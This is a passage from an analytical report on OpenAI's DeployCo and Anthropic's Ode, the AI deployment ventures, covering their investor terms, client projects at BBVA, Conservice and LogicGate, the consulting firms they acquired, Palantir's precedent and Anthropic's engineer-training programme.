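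Sharing the cost is the weakest of these reasons. A company normally has to include any business it controls in its own accounts, so DeployCo's spending would still appear in OpenAI's results. OpenAI, which expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, could use other people's cash, but at a cost of 17.5% a year.

Fees for engineers' time are unlikely to cover that price for some years. Suppose DeployCo had 300 engineers and charged customers $500,000 a year for each. Its revenue would be $150 million, before paying the engineers, while the investors' guaranteed return would be $700 million in the first year alone. DeployCo would have to grow very fast, or OpenAI would have to make its money elsewhere, most obviously from its models. Every system the engineers build runs on OpenAI's models, and a customer that has rebuilt its billing or credit checks around them will probably keep paying to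 use them long after the engineers leave.

The cap also makes the deal more attractive to OpenAI than it first appears. If Axios is right about the cap, OpenAI keeps everything above it, so the investors would take less of a spectacular success than they would under a traditional structure. The Next Web argued that they would take more. An owner who expected DeployCo to become enormously valuable might well prefer promising 17.5% a year to selling ordinary shares.

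The investors' terms suggest less confidence than their public remarks. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, said the market for AI services would eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to 赵's account of a Wall Street Journal report. An investor sure of that would want uncapped common shares, but TPG and the others accepted a limit on their gains in exchange for protection from loss. Ranjan said the preferred terms had given Brookfield "a lot of confidence" about the downside, although he also expected to keep "meaningful upside".

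There are more innocent explanations for these terms. Investors with a small stake and no control often ask for preferred terms, and OpenAI wanted more than money from these firms, which gave them a strong bargaining position. Dehl said Brookfield had invested mainly for strategic reasons, meaning early access to OpenAI's technology and engineers for the companies it owns. Brookfield's listed arm cut its share of the investment from $150 million to $100 million because other institutions wanted some of it.

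Still, the guarantee made much of the investors' risk depend on OpenAI rather than DeployCo. If DeployCo fails, they will get their return only if OpenAI can pay it in 2031. They seem to have been more confident that OpenAI could pay than that DeployCo would succeed. TPG also owns a stake in OpenAI, so it would bear a little of the cost of its own guarantee.

### How an engagement runs

In August, TPG gave the first example from its own portfolio, saying that DeployCo had begun working with Conservice, which manages utility services for its clients. The work involves automating bill intake and exception handling, and using machine learning to improve quality control. TPG did not describe how the engineers did this, but the example is concrete enough to illustrate the steps that OpenAI set out at the launch.

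During the diagnostic at a company like Conservice, the engineers would probably look for jobs in which many people read documents and type what they find into another system. They would need to know how many bills arrive, how long each one takes to process and how often people make mistakes.

The customer's leaders and operating teams then help choose the workflows. Leaders can say which costs matter most to the business. Operating teams know what happens to a bill that arrives twice or has no account number, cases the written procedure may not mention. Choosing only a few workflows keeps the project manageable, because each needs its own connections and tests.

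According to OpenAI, the engineers build each system by connecting the model to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes. For a utility bill, the data would include the bill and the client's earlier bills, and the tools would include the accounting software where the amount is recorded. Controls are the rules about who may change an amount or approve a payment, and the model has to follow them as an employee would. The business process determines where a bill goes when the system cannot read it.

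OpenAI did not explain how its engineers test a system before putting it into use, but a natural method would be to run it on several thousand old bills with known answers. The engineers could then see which kinds of bill it gets wrong and send those to a person. Once the results are good enough, the system goes into daily use, and staff who used to type in every bill deal mainly with the exceptions.

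Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house FDE programme, told the Wall Street Journal that some of its engagements stop at a proof of concept and others continue to full deployment. A customer that stops at a proof of concept has paid for engineers to show only that a system can work, and its staff still work as they did before.

OpenAI promised "measurable results", but its outline doesn't include a step for measuring them. A customer that didn't record how long it took to process a bill before the project can't work out how much time the project saved. The outline also omits the price and the handover, including who maintains the system after the engineers leave. Since OpenAI wants its customers' systems to improve with each new model, it may not expect the engineers to leave for good.

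### The credit-risk tool at BBVA

The most detailed account of this kind of work comes from BBVA, which began using OpenAI's products well before DeployCo existed. According to OpenAI, BBVA employees created more than 2,900 custom versions of ChatGPT in five months, including one that gathered information from various sources for credit-risk analysts. The bank later agreed to extend ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 of its employees, ten times as many as before, and OpenAI named risk analysis as one of the areas the two companies would work on.

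A team in the bank's risk department had spent months building an AI application to analyse credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay. It was accurate less than 60% of the time. An OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different way to build it, which included AI agents that only reviewed other agents' work. Accuracy rose to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of the bank's risk work.

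Suppose one agent reads a company's accounts and writes that its debts are twice its yearly earnings. A checking agent receives the statement and the accounts, looks up both numbers and redoes the division. If the first agent used the wrong year's earnings, the checker sends the statement back. Checking a specific claim is often easier than producing a whole analysis, so a model can catch mistakes that it would also make.

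Checkers with a modest success rate could produce the reported gain. If the tool got 60 out of 100 answers right, catching and correcting half of the 40 mistakes would raise the score to 80. The checkers would need to catch more mistakes if they also rejected some correct answers, and they would probably miss more if they ran on the same model as the tool and misread the accounts in the same way. López did not say how much of the improvement came from the checkers rather than the rest of the new design.

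This is decent evidence that an experienced engineer can help. The bank's own team had already worked on the problem for months with access to the same supplier's models. According to López, the bank learned from the engineer how such a system should be built, which is the kind of help both ventures promise. But new models may have appeared during the project, and nobody knows how far the team would have got alone with a few more months.

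The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret because the published account does not define it. It could be the share of facts that the tool extracted correctly or the share of its judgements that matched an analyst's. At 80%, one answer in five is wrong. Unless the tool flags doubtful answers, an analyst has to check all of them, and the bank may save little time. Chen and Stratton found the same difficulty at software firms, where AI agents wrote code faster than colleagues could review it.

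Accuracy does not measure profit either. To know whether the project was profitable, BBVA would have to compare the cost of the engineer and the models with the hours its analysts saved and the bad loans it avoided. It has not published such a comparison.

BBVA has a reason to praise the work because it owns part of DeployCo. Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) confirms that the law firm represented the bank in the investment. The bank may have invested because it liked what the engineer had done, which would count in DeployCo's favour, but its praise is still not independent. The engineer also came from OpenAI's in-house programme, so the case shows what DeployCo's model can do but isn't evidence of DeployCo's own performance.

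### Whether DeployCo serves mid-sized companies

Anthropic and its partners set up their venture for mid-sized companies. OpenAI's launch announcement for DeployCo mentions businesses of various sizes and does not single out mid-sized ones, although much of DeployCo's money comes from firms that own such companies. The announcement lists the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic among Tomoro's past clients. In August, TPG described DeployCo's purpose as removing the obstacles to AI adoption "among large enterprises".

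The first customers fit that description. At the end of July DeployCo was still choosing them and planned to prioritize companies with a long-standing relationship with OpenAI, according to 赵. A community bank or a regional health system is unlikely to be among those companies. BBVA, which has 120,000 employees, is much more typical. DeployCo's engineers also work in OpenAI's Enterprise Frontier Program, where they join a customer's own AI team. OpenAI's examples alongside the programme include a manufacturer planning more than $1 billion of capital spending and a bank whose back office handles hundreds of millions of events a year. A network of physician practices with a small IT department, like the one in Anthropic's example, would probably have no AI team for the engineers to join.

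Starting with large customers makes commercial sense. A system that saves 5% of working hours is worth a hundred times as much in a department of 5,000 people as in one of 50, while the engineers' work may be much the same. OpenAI's engineers can also start sooner with existing clients, which have already agreed contracts and security rules with the company.

DeployCo does not have the staff to reach many smaller companies. With 300 engineers in teams of one to five, it could work for 60 to 300 customers at a time, while its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. To serve the rest, it would have to turn what it builds for one customer into something others can use with little help. OpenAI said it hoped to "generalize the most effective solution patterns". Conservice could be a useful test of this, because other companies also handle large numbers of bills.

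### Customers, staff and results by December 2026

DeployCo's staff grew mostly through acquisitions. With Tomoro and Northslope, it had hundreds of engineers by the end of July. OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its in-house team temporarily, which would help the new company get started but would not increase the total number of engineers available to OpenAI's customers.

Few customers had been publicly named by early December. Conservice is the clearest case, and TPG, which owns part or most of it, is also DeployCo's lead investor. BBVA's tool came out of the earlier programme. OpenAI does not appear to have published DeployCo's revenue, its number of customers or the results of any completed engagement.

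The company's projects can last for years, so the lack of results after seven months does not mean that the work is going badly. The investors have been more positive than the evidence so far supports. In August, a few days after reports that DeployCo was still picking its first customers, Winkelried said the partnership was "already unlocking value in our portfolio" but gave no figure.

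## Ode, the services company Anthropic founded with Blackstone

Anthropic owns a much smaller share of Ode than OpenAI owns of DeployCo, and it seems to have promised its fellow investors much less. Anthropic is a minority shareholder on a par with lead investors such as Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, according to Axios. Ode's backers agreed to pay in $1.5 billion as the company needs it.

### Who owns Ode, and on what terms

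Those two firms and Anthropic committed about $300 million each, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that relays a Wall Street Journal report. In April Anthropic had been considering about $200 million. Goldman Sachs put in about $150 million, according to The Machine Herald (2026). This figure is the least certain because an AI model writes the site's articles. A smaller stake would fit the July launch release from Hellman & Friedman (2026), which lists the bank among the other investors, although the partners had named it as a founder in May. The other investors also include the investment firms Apollo Global Management, General Atlantic and Leonard Green, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. If all these figures are right, those five committed about $450 million in total.

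Axios reported that the $1.5 billion was also Ode's de facto valuation. That leaves nothing for the company's value before the cash went in, so the investors paid no premium for Anthropic's name or for its engineers' early knowledge of Claude. OpenAI's investors accepted that DeployCo was worth $10 billion before they had paid anything. If Ode's shares follow the money, each of the three lead partners owns:

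300 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2, or 20%.

The outside investors would then have paid $1.2 billion for 80% of Ode, while DeployCo's outside investors paid roughly three times as much for less than 30% of that company.

Ode's investors appear to hold common equity. Reuters reported in March that Anthropic was offering it, and Axios called the two ventures' structures quite different and mentioned a guaranteed return only for OpenAI's. On OpenAI's terms, a $300 million investment would be worth at least $672 million after five years, assuming that the guaranteed 17.5% annual return compounds and that OpenAI could pay. A fifth of Ode would be worth that much only if Ode were worth about $3.4 billion. If Ode were worth $500 million, that stake would be worth $100 million, and the investor would have no claim on Anthropic for the difference.

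In return, common shareholders have no cap on their gains. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that Chris Taylor, Ode's chief executive, told the news site TechCrunch it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday". Ode is unlikely to reach that value by selling engineers' time. If investors valued it at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need revenue of $100 billion. That would take 200,000 engineers who each brought in $500,000 a year, and Ode had about 160 engineers in August.

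The arrangement is cheap and fairly safe for Anthropic. It could lose its $300 million, but it owes the other investors nothing if Ode fails. Because Anthropic doesn't control Ode, most of Ode's wage bill should stay out of Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic also earns money whenever a client's new system uses Claude, whether or not Ode makes a profit.

Anthropic gives up some control by sharing ownership of Ode. Rodney Zemmel, who runs the Blackstone team that works with its portfolio companies, sits on Ode's board, according to Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic*. Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", meaning they use Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models where they can't. Most of Ode's owners have good reason to allow this, because a failed project would hurt all of them, while only Anthropic loses a sale when a project succeeds with another company's model.

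### From an unnamed venture to Ode

The announcement in May did not name the company or say who would run it. Within the month the venture had bought Fractional AI, a services firm that Taylor and Eddie Siegel had founded in 2024. On 15 July the partners launched the company as Ode with Anthropic. Taylor became chief executive and Siegel chief technology officer, the jobs they had held at Fractional. Their old team and some engineers from Anthropic formed the core of the company. In August Ode bought a second firm, Casper Studios.

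Ode's leaders came from a small business that already did this work, which probably helped it start quickly. Hellman & Friedman say that many of the staff have founded technology companies, and that most have an advanced degree and at least ten years' experience. Such people are expensive, which is awkward for a company meant to serve customers that can't afford their own engineers.

### The customers Anthropic had in mind

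Anthropic said the venture would fill a gap in its sales, because systems integrators already served the largest enterprises but mid-sized companies, such as community banks, lacked the staff to build their own AI systems. This division of customers also let Anthropic open a services company without telling its consulting partners that it wanted their clients. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street*, still saw the venture as competing directly with those partners.

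Ode's best-known clients by November were LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, and Citrin Cooperman, an accounting firm. Software and business services companies made up a large part of the client list, and they seem less likely than a community bank to have nobody who could build an AI system. LogicGate already had plans for AI agents when it hired Ode, and their joint release, Business Wire's *Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate Announce Partnership to Scale Expert-Led Client Outcomes*, describes Ode's job as helping to "scale and accelerate" them. LogicGate seems to have paid mainly for speed and extra staff.

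Price may explain some of this. LogicGate's project cost a few million dollars. For the median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, a $3 million fee would equal 6.5% of annual sales and about 86 times its planned AI spending for 2026. Many of Anthropic's intended customers are bigger than the median company, but a regional health system with thin margins would still find such a fee hard to justify. Ode could charge less if it didn't have to start each project from scratch.

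### What Ode could reuse from one client to the next

Axios had described reusable "templates", but Anthropic's own announcement doesn't mention them and emphasises systems built around each organisation. The two descriptions are compatible if a template is a starting point that engineers adapt.

Anthropic's example of a network of physician practices illustrates how much work Ode could reuse from one client to the next. If Ode built a tool to draft prior authorisation requests for one network, a tool for a second network would follow the same steps, from finding the relevant facts in a patient's record to getting a clinician's approval. Ode could reuse the instructions that guide Claude through those steps, the screen on which clinicians check drafts, and the method of testing the tool on old requests with known outcomes. Much of a medical coding tool would also be reusable, because billing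 codes are largely standard across the United States.

If both networks kept their records in the same system, the engineers could adapt the connection they built for the first, although clinics often set up the same product differently. If the second network used another system, they would have to build a new connection. Criteria from a national insurer would apply at both networks, but those from a local insurer might not.

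Other parts are specific to one customer. Each network decides who may see a record and who follows up on a refused request. The first network's patient data would have to stay where it was. Good test results at the first network wouldn't prove that the tool was safe at the second, where doctors might write their notes differently. Anthropic wanted its engineers to talk with clinicians because clinicians know how they spend their time, and the engineers would have to repeat those conversations at the second network.

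In an invented example, the first project takes 60 weeks of engineers' time: 25 for the general tool, 20 for the connections, and 15 for testing and working with staff. At the second network, adapting the general tool takes 5 weeks, and testing and working with staff still takes 15. The connections take 10 weeks if the record systems match and 20 if they don't. The second project therefore takes 30 or 40 weeks, a saving of a half or a third. Further projects might be a little quicker, but the 15 weeks with each customer's staff would hardly shrink. Templates could make Ode's projects considerably cheaper, but each new project would still cost far more than another copy of a software product, which costs almost nothing.

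### Fixed fees and outcome-based fees

According to Lichtenberg, Sequoia partner Julien Bek argued in April that the next great company would sell outcomes, such as processed insurance claims, instead of software. Sequoia later invested in Ode, which for now mostly sells projects at a fixed price. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to charge clients.

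*Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), Le Fil IA's French summary of that article, reports that Ode has several dozen clients. Most pay Ode a fixed fee to develop and launch a custom tool. Fewer than 10% pay bonuses that depend on results, a share Ode wants to increase. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so some of these details may be wrong.

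For Ode, a fixed fee is already better than hourly billing. Siegel said on a podcast in early December that if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, halves the hours in a project, a firm that bills by the hour needs twice as much work to earn the same (Neely, 2026, *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem*). With a fixed fee, the firm keeps what it saves by working faster and bears the cost if it runs late. Siegel also said that Ode had taken over work from a firm with more than 30 people on the job, while Ode's teams had long consisted of two engineers and a part-time product manager. Neely notes that Siegel has an interest in making this comparison. It also doesn't establish that the two teams did the same amount of work.

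Under a fixed fee, the client pays even if the finished tool brings no gain. An outcome-based fee moves some of that risk to Ode, but both sides must first agree on a baseline (how the work went before), a measure (what they will count) and a target (the result that triggers payment). Ode negotiates these after the client has signed, at the end of an exploratory phase in which it collects data. That order makes sense if the client has never recorded how long the work takes. But by then the client already has its engineers and a fixed price, so it has little reason to agree to pay more.

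In one of Siegel's examples, a client was paying about a dollar to process each document, and Ode expected to bring the cost down to about eight cents. Ode proposed a flat fee plus a share of any savings below twenty cents. The cost per document was an unusually simple measure, but the client still refused because it believed Ode could reach eight cents and wanted to keep the savings.

Ode was not asking for much. Of the 92 cents it expected to save on each document, the first 80 would have gone entirely to the client. Only the last 12 cents were open to sharing, so even if Ode had taken all of them, its bonus would have been:

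12 ÷ 92 = 0.13, or 13% of the saving.

On a million documents a year, that is $120,000 out of $920,000. The refusal suggests that, even with better measurement, clients who expect a project to succeed will prefer a flat fee so they can keep the gain, while clients who doubt it will prefer to pay only for results. Ode could end up with outcome-based fees mainly on the projects that clients expect to go badly.

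Most work is also harder to measure than documents. Le Fil IA reports that bonuses are usually tied to a target for EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and some accounting charges, in one division of the client's business. For example, a division with EBITDA of $10 million might owe Ode a bonus if it reaches $11 million. If Ode's tool saves $1 million but the division loses a customer worth $1.5 million in profit that year, EBITDA falls to $9.5 million and Ode gets no bonus, even though the tool worked. A price increase, on the other hand, might lift EBITDA enough to trigger the bonus even if nobody used the tool. The contract can include exceptions for such events, but only if the two sides anticipate them.

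Siegel also said that Ode may build for months before there is anything to measure, that some customers barely use what they receive, and that a team sometimes realises halfway through that it has been measuring the wrong thing. Neely advises starting with one project whose result both sides can count within three months, and agreeing on the measure before building anything.

Hyde, a smaller rival backed by the venture firms Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on results such as car sales targets. Fees tied to results are evidently possible when projects are short and the client already tracks the result, though car sales rise and fall for many reasons besides AI. It is also not yet possible to tell from Hyde's contracts how often it meets its targets.

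Every Blackstone company among Ode's clients, including Citrin Cooperman, pays a fixed fee, even though private equity owners already judge their companies by EBITDA and might seem ideal clients for outcome-based fees. Some of Ode's leaders had first suggested taking stakes in client companies, but Blackstone's teams rejected the idea and said they preferred performance bonuses. The fixed fees may only reflect how new the work is. Blackstone may also, like the client with the documents, prefer to keep the gains in companies it owns rather than share them with Ode, in which it has a one-fifth stake.

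A low share of Ode's fees is outcome-based, so its growth is also limited evidence about the productivity gap. A supplier paid mostly for measured results would have to show that its engineers produced them. Fixed fees are evidence only that clients expected the work to be worth the price.

### The LogicGate project

Ode's work for LogicGate is the most complete example, because both the fee and the result have been reported. LogicGate's software has to be set up to match each customer's rules, risks and approval procedures. Ode built an agent that cut this onboarding from 120 days to 90 or fewer, for a fixed fee of a few million dollars.

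Whether that was a good price depends on facts that neither company has published. Say that the fee was $3 million and that LogicGate gains 200 customers a year who each pay $100,000 annually. If customers start paying once the software is ready, finishing 30 days sooner brings in:

200 × $100,000 × 30 ÷ 365 = about $1.6 million a year.

LogicGate would recover the fee in a little under two years, before counting the cost of running the agent. But if customers pay from the day they sign, the faster set-up brings in no extra revenue directly. LogicGate would then have to benefit in other ways, such as by spending fewer staff hours on each customer. Cutting onboarding from 120 days to 90 doesn't necessarily reduce those hours, since part of that time is spent waiting for the customer to answer questions.

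The baseline is also uncertain. LogicGate's *Config Newton the World’s First Agentic GRC Engineer* gives a past range of 30 to 150 days, so the average depends heavily on who the customers are. If half of them take 150 days and half take 90, the average is 120. If the next year's customers are simpler, and only a fifth take 150 days while the rest take 90, the average falls to 102 without any agent, which would account for 18 of the 30 days. Ode and LogicGate would have had to agree on how to compare similar customers before they could tie a fee to this number.

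Config Newton, the product on that page, is an agent that LogicGate's staff already use to set up the software. LogicGate estimates that it makes customers' set-ups about 25% faster, the same proportion as a cut from 120 days to 90. It is probably not the agent Ode built, because it runs on a ChatGPT model, while the joint release says that Ode's work uses Anthropic's models. LogicGate also plans to offer Config Newton to customers in 2027, whereas it planned to launch Ode's agent at the end of November 2026. If they are separate products, LogicGate had a similar tool of its own, and Ode may account for less than the full 30-day reduction. The project is reasonable evidence that Ode can finish something a client wants to use and sell, but much weaker evidence of how much the client gained.

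### Who keeps the software

LogicGate owns all the intellectual property in the agent and can sell it to other businesses without paying Ode a royalty. Ode's other clients generally keep their software on similar terms. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic's own engineers have instead asked to keep the software they design and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused.

A company that licenses its billing system from Anthropic might lose the system if it stopped paying. It would also have explained its business to engineers who could use what they learned to build for a competitor. A client that owns the code can hire someone else to maintain it, adapt it to another company's model or, like LogicGate, turn it into a product. But the client still depends on Anthropic, because it pays for each request the system sends to Claude and would have to test everything again if it moved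 to another model.

Ode can offer clients more generous terms than Anthropic's engineers can because it charges for building the software and doesn't depend on licence fees. Anthropic loses little as long as the clients' systems keep using Claude. But the terms make it harder for Ode to turn its work into reusable templates. If one network of physician practices owns its prior authorisation tool outright, Ode can't simply install a copy at another. Consulting contracts often give the client whatever the supplier builds specially for it and let the supplier keep its general-purpose components. Ode has not published its contracts, so it is unclear which components it keeps, if any. If clients own everything, Ode's engineers can take little to the next project except what they have learned.

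## The services firms that the ventures bought

Both ventures started with a lot of money but few engineers. Reuters reported on 5 May that they planned to spend most of the money buying firms that could supply hundreds of engineers, and that OpenAI's venture was already close to making three such acquisitions. Reuters suggested that the ventures could consolidate a market of many small consulting and IT firms.

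By the end of August, each venture had announced two purchases. These purchases help test the claim that engineers were scarce, because a company that can easily hire the people it needs has little reason to buy their employer.

### The four purchases

OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro on 11 May, the day it launched DeployCo. Tomoro was started in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Acquires Tomoro for a New $4 Billion AI Deployment Company*. Its clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the mobile game maker Supercell. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* called the deal smart because it gave DeployCo "a running start", and said Tomoro had 150 forward deployed engineers. OpenAI's count of 150 also included deployment specialists, so the number of engineers was lower. The purchase was presumably one of the three deals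 in the Reuters report, which didn't name them.

Ten days later Anthropic's venture, which still had no name, announced that it had bought Fractional AI. Taylor and Siegel had founded the San Francisco firm with Travis May, their former colleague at the data company LiveRamp, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Fractional had already worked for portfolio companies of Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, both investors said in Blackstone's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* (2026). It was also a partner of OpenAI, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported that it would end the eleven-month-old partnership when it joined the new company.

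Northslope, which OpenAI agreed to buy for DeployCo in July, was largely a Palantir offshoot. Former Palantir engineers founded it in 2024, and more than 90% of its roughly 100 employees had worked at Palantir, according to *Northslope*, a profile on the jobs site Built In Dublin. In January Northslope said it had raised $22 million and its revenue had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. Dallas Innovates reported in *Dallas' Goldcrest Capital Co‑Leads $22M Series A* that funds founded by Palantir's first independent director and its former finance chief led the investment.

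*OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) says that Northslope alone would add hundreds of engineers. Axios, which broke the story, wrote that the deal would bring DeployCo's total to hundreds. Axios's version fits the jobs profile better, since 150 people from Tomoro and 100 from Northslope make about 250.

Casper Studios, which Ode bought on 20 August, was much smaller. It had about a dozen technical consultants and had worked with Netflix and Pepsi, according to a report by The Information relayed by the news site The State of AI. Jay Singh founded it in 2022 after about six years at LinkedIn. Ode's engineers build custom systems for the hardest problems, while Casper does the higher-volume work of connecting Claude to software that a client's staff already use, according to *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* (Dina,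 2026).

The two firms had already shared a client, the software company Sphera. Ode built a custom tool there, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Millward reports Ode's claim that this reduced bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70%, but it is unclear what that figure measures.

Casper was the venture's second purchase overall and its first as Ode, since the venture bought Fractional before taking the name Ode. Hornstein, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, was therefore right to call Casper the first purchase since the July launch, and Dina was right to count two since May.

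Neither venture disclosed what it paid for any of the four firms. DeployCo has probably spent only a small part of its money on acquisitions. Even if it paid $2 million for each of its 250 new employees, a very generous price for a consulting firm, it would have spent $500 million, an eighth of its $4 billion. If Reuters' sources described the plan correctly, DeployCo still has a lot left to buy.

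### Why buy a firm instead of hiring

The obvious reason to buy Tomoro was speed. If DeployCo recruited ten good engineers a month, it would need fifteen months to match Tomoro's staff, and OpenAI would have replaced its models several times by then. Buying Tomoro took one agreement and a few months of regulatory review.

A firm's employees also know how to work together. They have already settled who talks to the customer, who writes the code and how they test it, whereas new recruits would have to work that out during their first customer's project.

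It is also hard to tell which candidates are good. Few have a long record in such a new job, and an interview reveals little about how someone will handle a sceptical finance department. A finished system at a supermarket chain is better evidence, and the supermarket can vouch for it to the next customer. Ode's owners Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman had also watched Fractional work inside companies they owned, and Ode's engineers had worked beside Casper's.

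Ode's purchase of Casper may be the best evidence that experienced engineers were hard to hire one at a time. Ode had $1.5 billion in commitments and Anthropic's name to attract recruits, yet it bought a firm of a dozen people that, according to The State of AI, had no proprietary technology. Ode may also have wanted Casper's clients, or Singh as a manager, but the difficulty of hiring is the simplest explanation.

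Other large companies wanted the same people. Millward notes that Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business had all invested in teams of forward deployed engineers. The shortage was real, but bidding among five or six rich rivals may have caused it as much as customers' needs did.

The purchases do not relieve that shortage. Jon Gray of Blackstone said in May that the new company would help by increasing the number of skilled people, but an acquisition only gives them a new employer. Fractional's engineers had been helping customers use OpenAI's models, and after the sale they helped customers use Claude, so Anthropic's gain was partly OpenAI's loss.

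### What the buyers risk

A consulting firm owns little besides its contracts and reputation, so a buyer can lose most of what it paid for if the staff resign. Ode is especially exposed because more than half of its engineers once founded startups, according to Dina. People who have started one company are more likely than most to leave and start another, particularly after a sale has made some of them richer. Buyers usually spread the payment over several years and make it depend on people staying. Neither OpenAI nor Ode has said whether it did this.

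The acquired firms may also dislike being part of a larger company. Northslope described itself as closer to a product startup than a traditional services firm, with small teams that move fast. At DeployCo, its engineers have a parent company that owns the models and investors that include McKinsey and Capgemini. Fractional has less to adjust to at Ode, because its founders run the venture and its old team is at the centre of it. A Blackstone executive compared Ode's engineers to special forces, as opposed to an army. The comparison is flattering for a small firm, but Ode would find it harder to live up to if it grew.

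Clients that already use a rival's models pose another difficulty. A company that hired Fractional in 2025 may well run a system on an OpenAI model. If Ode insisted on replacing it with Claude, the client would have to pay for new tests and might get nothing better. Ode can avoid this problem because it uses rivals' models where Claude doesn't fit. Constellation Research saw no chance that DeployCo would use an Anthropic model, even a better one, and expected executives to worry about lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier that is expensive to leave. Tomoro had worked closely with OpenAI from the start, so few of its clients are likely to mind. Northslope's clients might, since their systems run on Palantir's software and it is unclear whether DeployCo will keep building on it.

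Part of the acquired staff's time was also already committed to existing clients. DeployCo can't send Tomoro's engineers to TPG's portfolio companies until they finish their work for Tomoro's clients or someone replaces them.

### How Palantir turned custom work into software

Reuters compared both ventures to Palantir, where the FDE role began. In Palantir's early years, its engineers often had to write a lot of new software for each customer. The company managed to make some of that work useful to later customers.

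Suppose an engineer at an aircraft factory writes a program to match late deliveries with the planes they will delay, and another engineer writes a similar program for engines at a car factory. Programmers at their company's headquarters notice that both customers needed to link records of parts, suppliers and orders, so they build a general tool for linking records. At a third factory, the engineer only has to specify which records to link, and can spend the time saved on a problem nobody has solved yet.

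Palantir put many of these general tools into Foundry, a platform for businesses that it released in 2016. Around that time, its FDEs stopped outnumbering its ordinary software engineers.

The method was slow and expensive. In 2019, sixteen years after its founding, Palantir lost about $580 million on revenue of $743 million, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Revenue grew by 25% that year, and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 67%, which is low for a software company. By 2024, revenue had reached almost $2.9 billion and gross margin had risen to 80%, according to the company's annual accounts. Demand for AI explains some of that growth, but a company that wrote each system from scratch would have needed nearly four times as many engineers to earn that much, and its margin would hardly have risen.

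Northslope built a business on Foundry and Palantir's AI platform without owning either, a sign of how general Palantir's software had become. It said it could deliver results in weeks instead of years. Adam Ross, a former Palantir director whose fund invested in Northslope, said "the next Palantir will be built on Palantir". OpenAI presumably wanted the team's way of working more than its knowledge of Palantir's software.

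Unlike Palantir, the two ventures have the advantage of starting with a model that can already read contracts and write code for any customer. But they may find it harder than Palantir did to reuse what their engineers add. Palantir owned its general tools and could charge each new customer for them, whereas Ode's clients generally keep the software Ode builds. OpenAI has said it wants to turn DeployCo's best solutions into patterns for other customers. That is closer to Palantir's practice, but DeployCo is too new to have shown that it can do this.

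### How many companies the engineers could serve

An illustrative calculation shows why reuse matters so much. Say that Tomoro's 150 people all work as engineers in teams of three, and that each team finishes two engagements a year:

150 ÷ 3 × 2 = 100 companies a year.

DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If Tomoro's staff served 100 of them a year, they would need 20 years to serve each one once. The table changes one assumption at a time.

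| What changes | Companies served in a year | Years to serve 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Northslope's 100 people join | 167 | 12 |
| Reusable software halves the time for each engagement | 200 | 10 |
| AI lets one engineer do the work of three | 300 | 6.7 |
| The number of staff doubles every year | 100 in the first year, 1,600 in the fifth | 4.3 |

Hiring has the largest effect, but doubling the staff every year means employing 2,400 people in the fifth year. DeployCo would have to add the equivalent of fifteen more Tomoros while competing with other employers for the same engineers. If reusable software and AI both worked as well as the table assumes, the original 150 people could serve 600 companies a year and finish in a little over three years without any hiring.

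The starting figures are rough. Two engagements a year is optimistic, since OpenAI's engineers have stayed with customers for months to years. One engagement also covers only a few workflows, and a company that likes the result will probably want more. But many of the 2,000 businesses won't want DeployCo's help, or will get it from someone else. If only one in five signed up, Tomoro's staff could serve them in four years.

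The shortage therefore depends heavily on demand. A company with a few dozen serious customers doesn't need thousands of engineers, and in late July DeployCo was still choosing its first customers. Even so, the ventures' investors expected far more customers than four small consulting firms could serve.

### Anthropic's plan to train 10,000 engineers

On 2 October Anthropic tried a more direct remedy, committing $100 million to train 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers", its own version of the job title, by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). It gave a lack of talent as the reason, and said that a small group of highly skilled people produced an outsized share of its customers' gains from AI.

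The trainees keep their jobs with the employers that send them. Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey sent engineers to the first groups, as did customers such as Morgan Stanley, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Each organisation nominates senior software engineers who write code themselves, according to *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026). The engineers don't need to have built an AI agent before, but each must have a specific Claude project to lead when they return.

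The training starts with three days in person, when the engineers work through simulated deployments with Anthropic's staff and licensed instructors. On the fourth day they take a graded practical test on a new scenario. They then spend twelve weeks leading a real project at their own organisation and taking it through security reviews, with support from Anthropic's engineers. Those who pass a final assessment earn a badge, and Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

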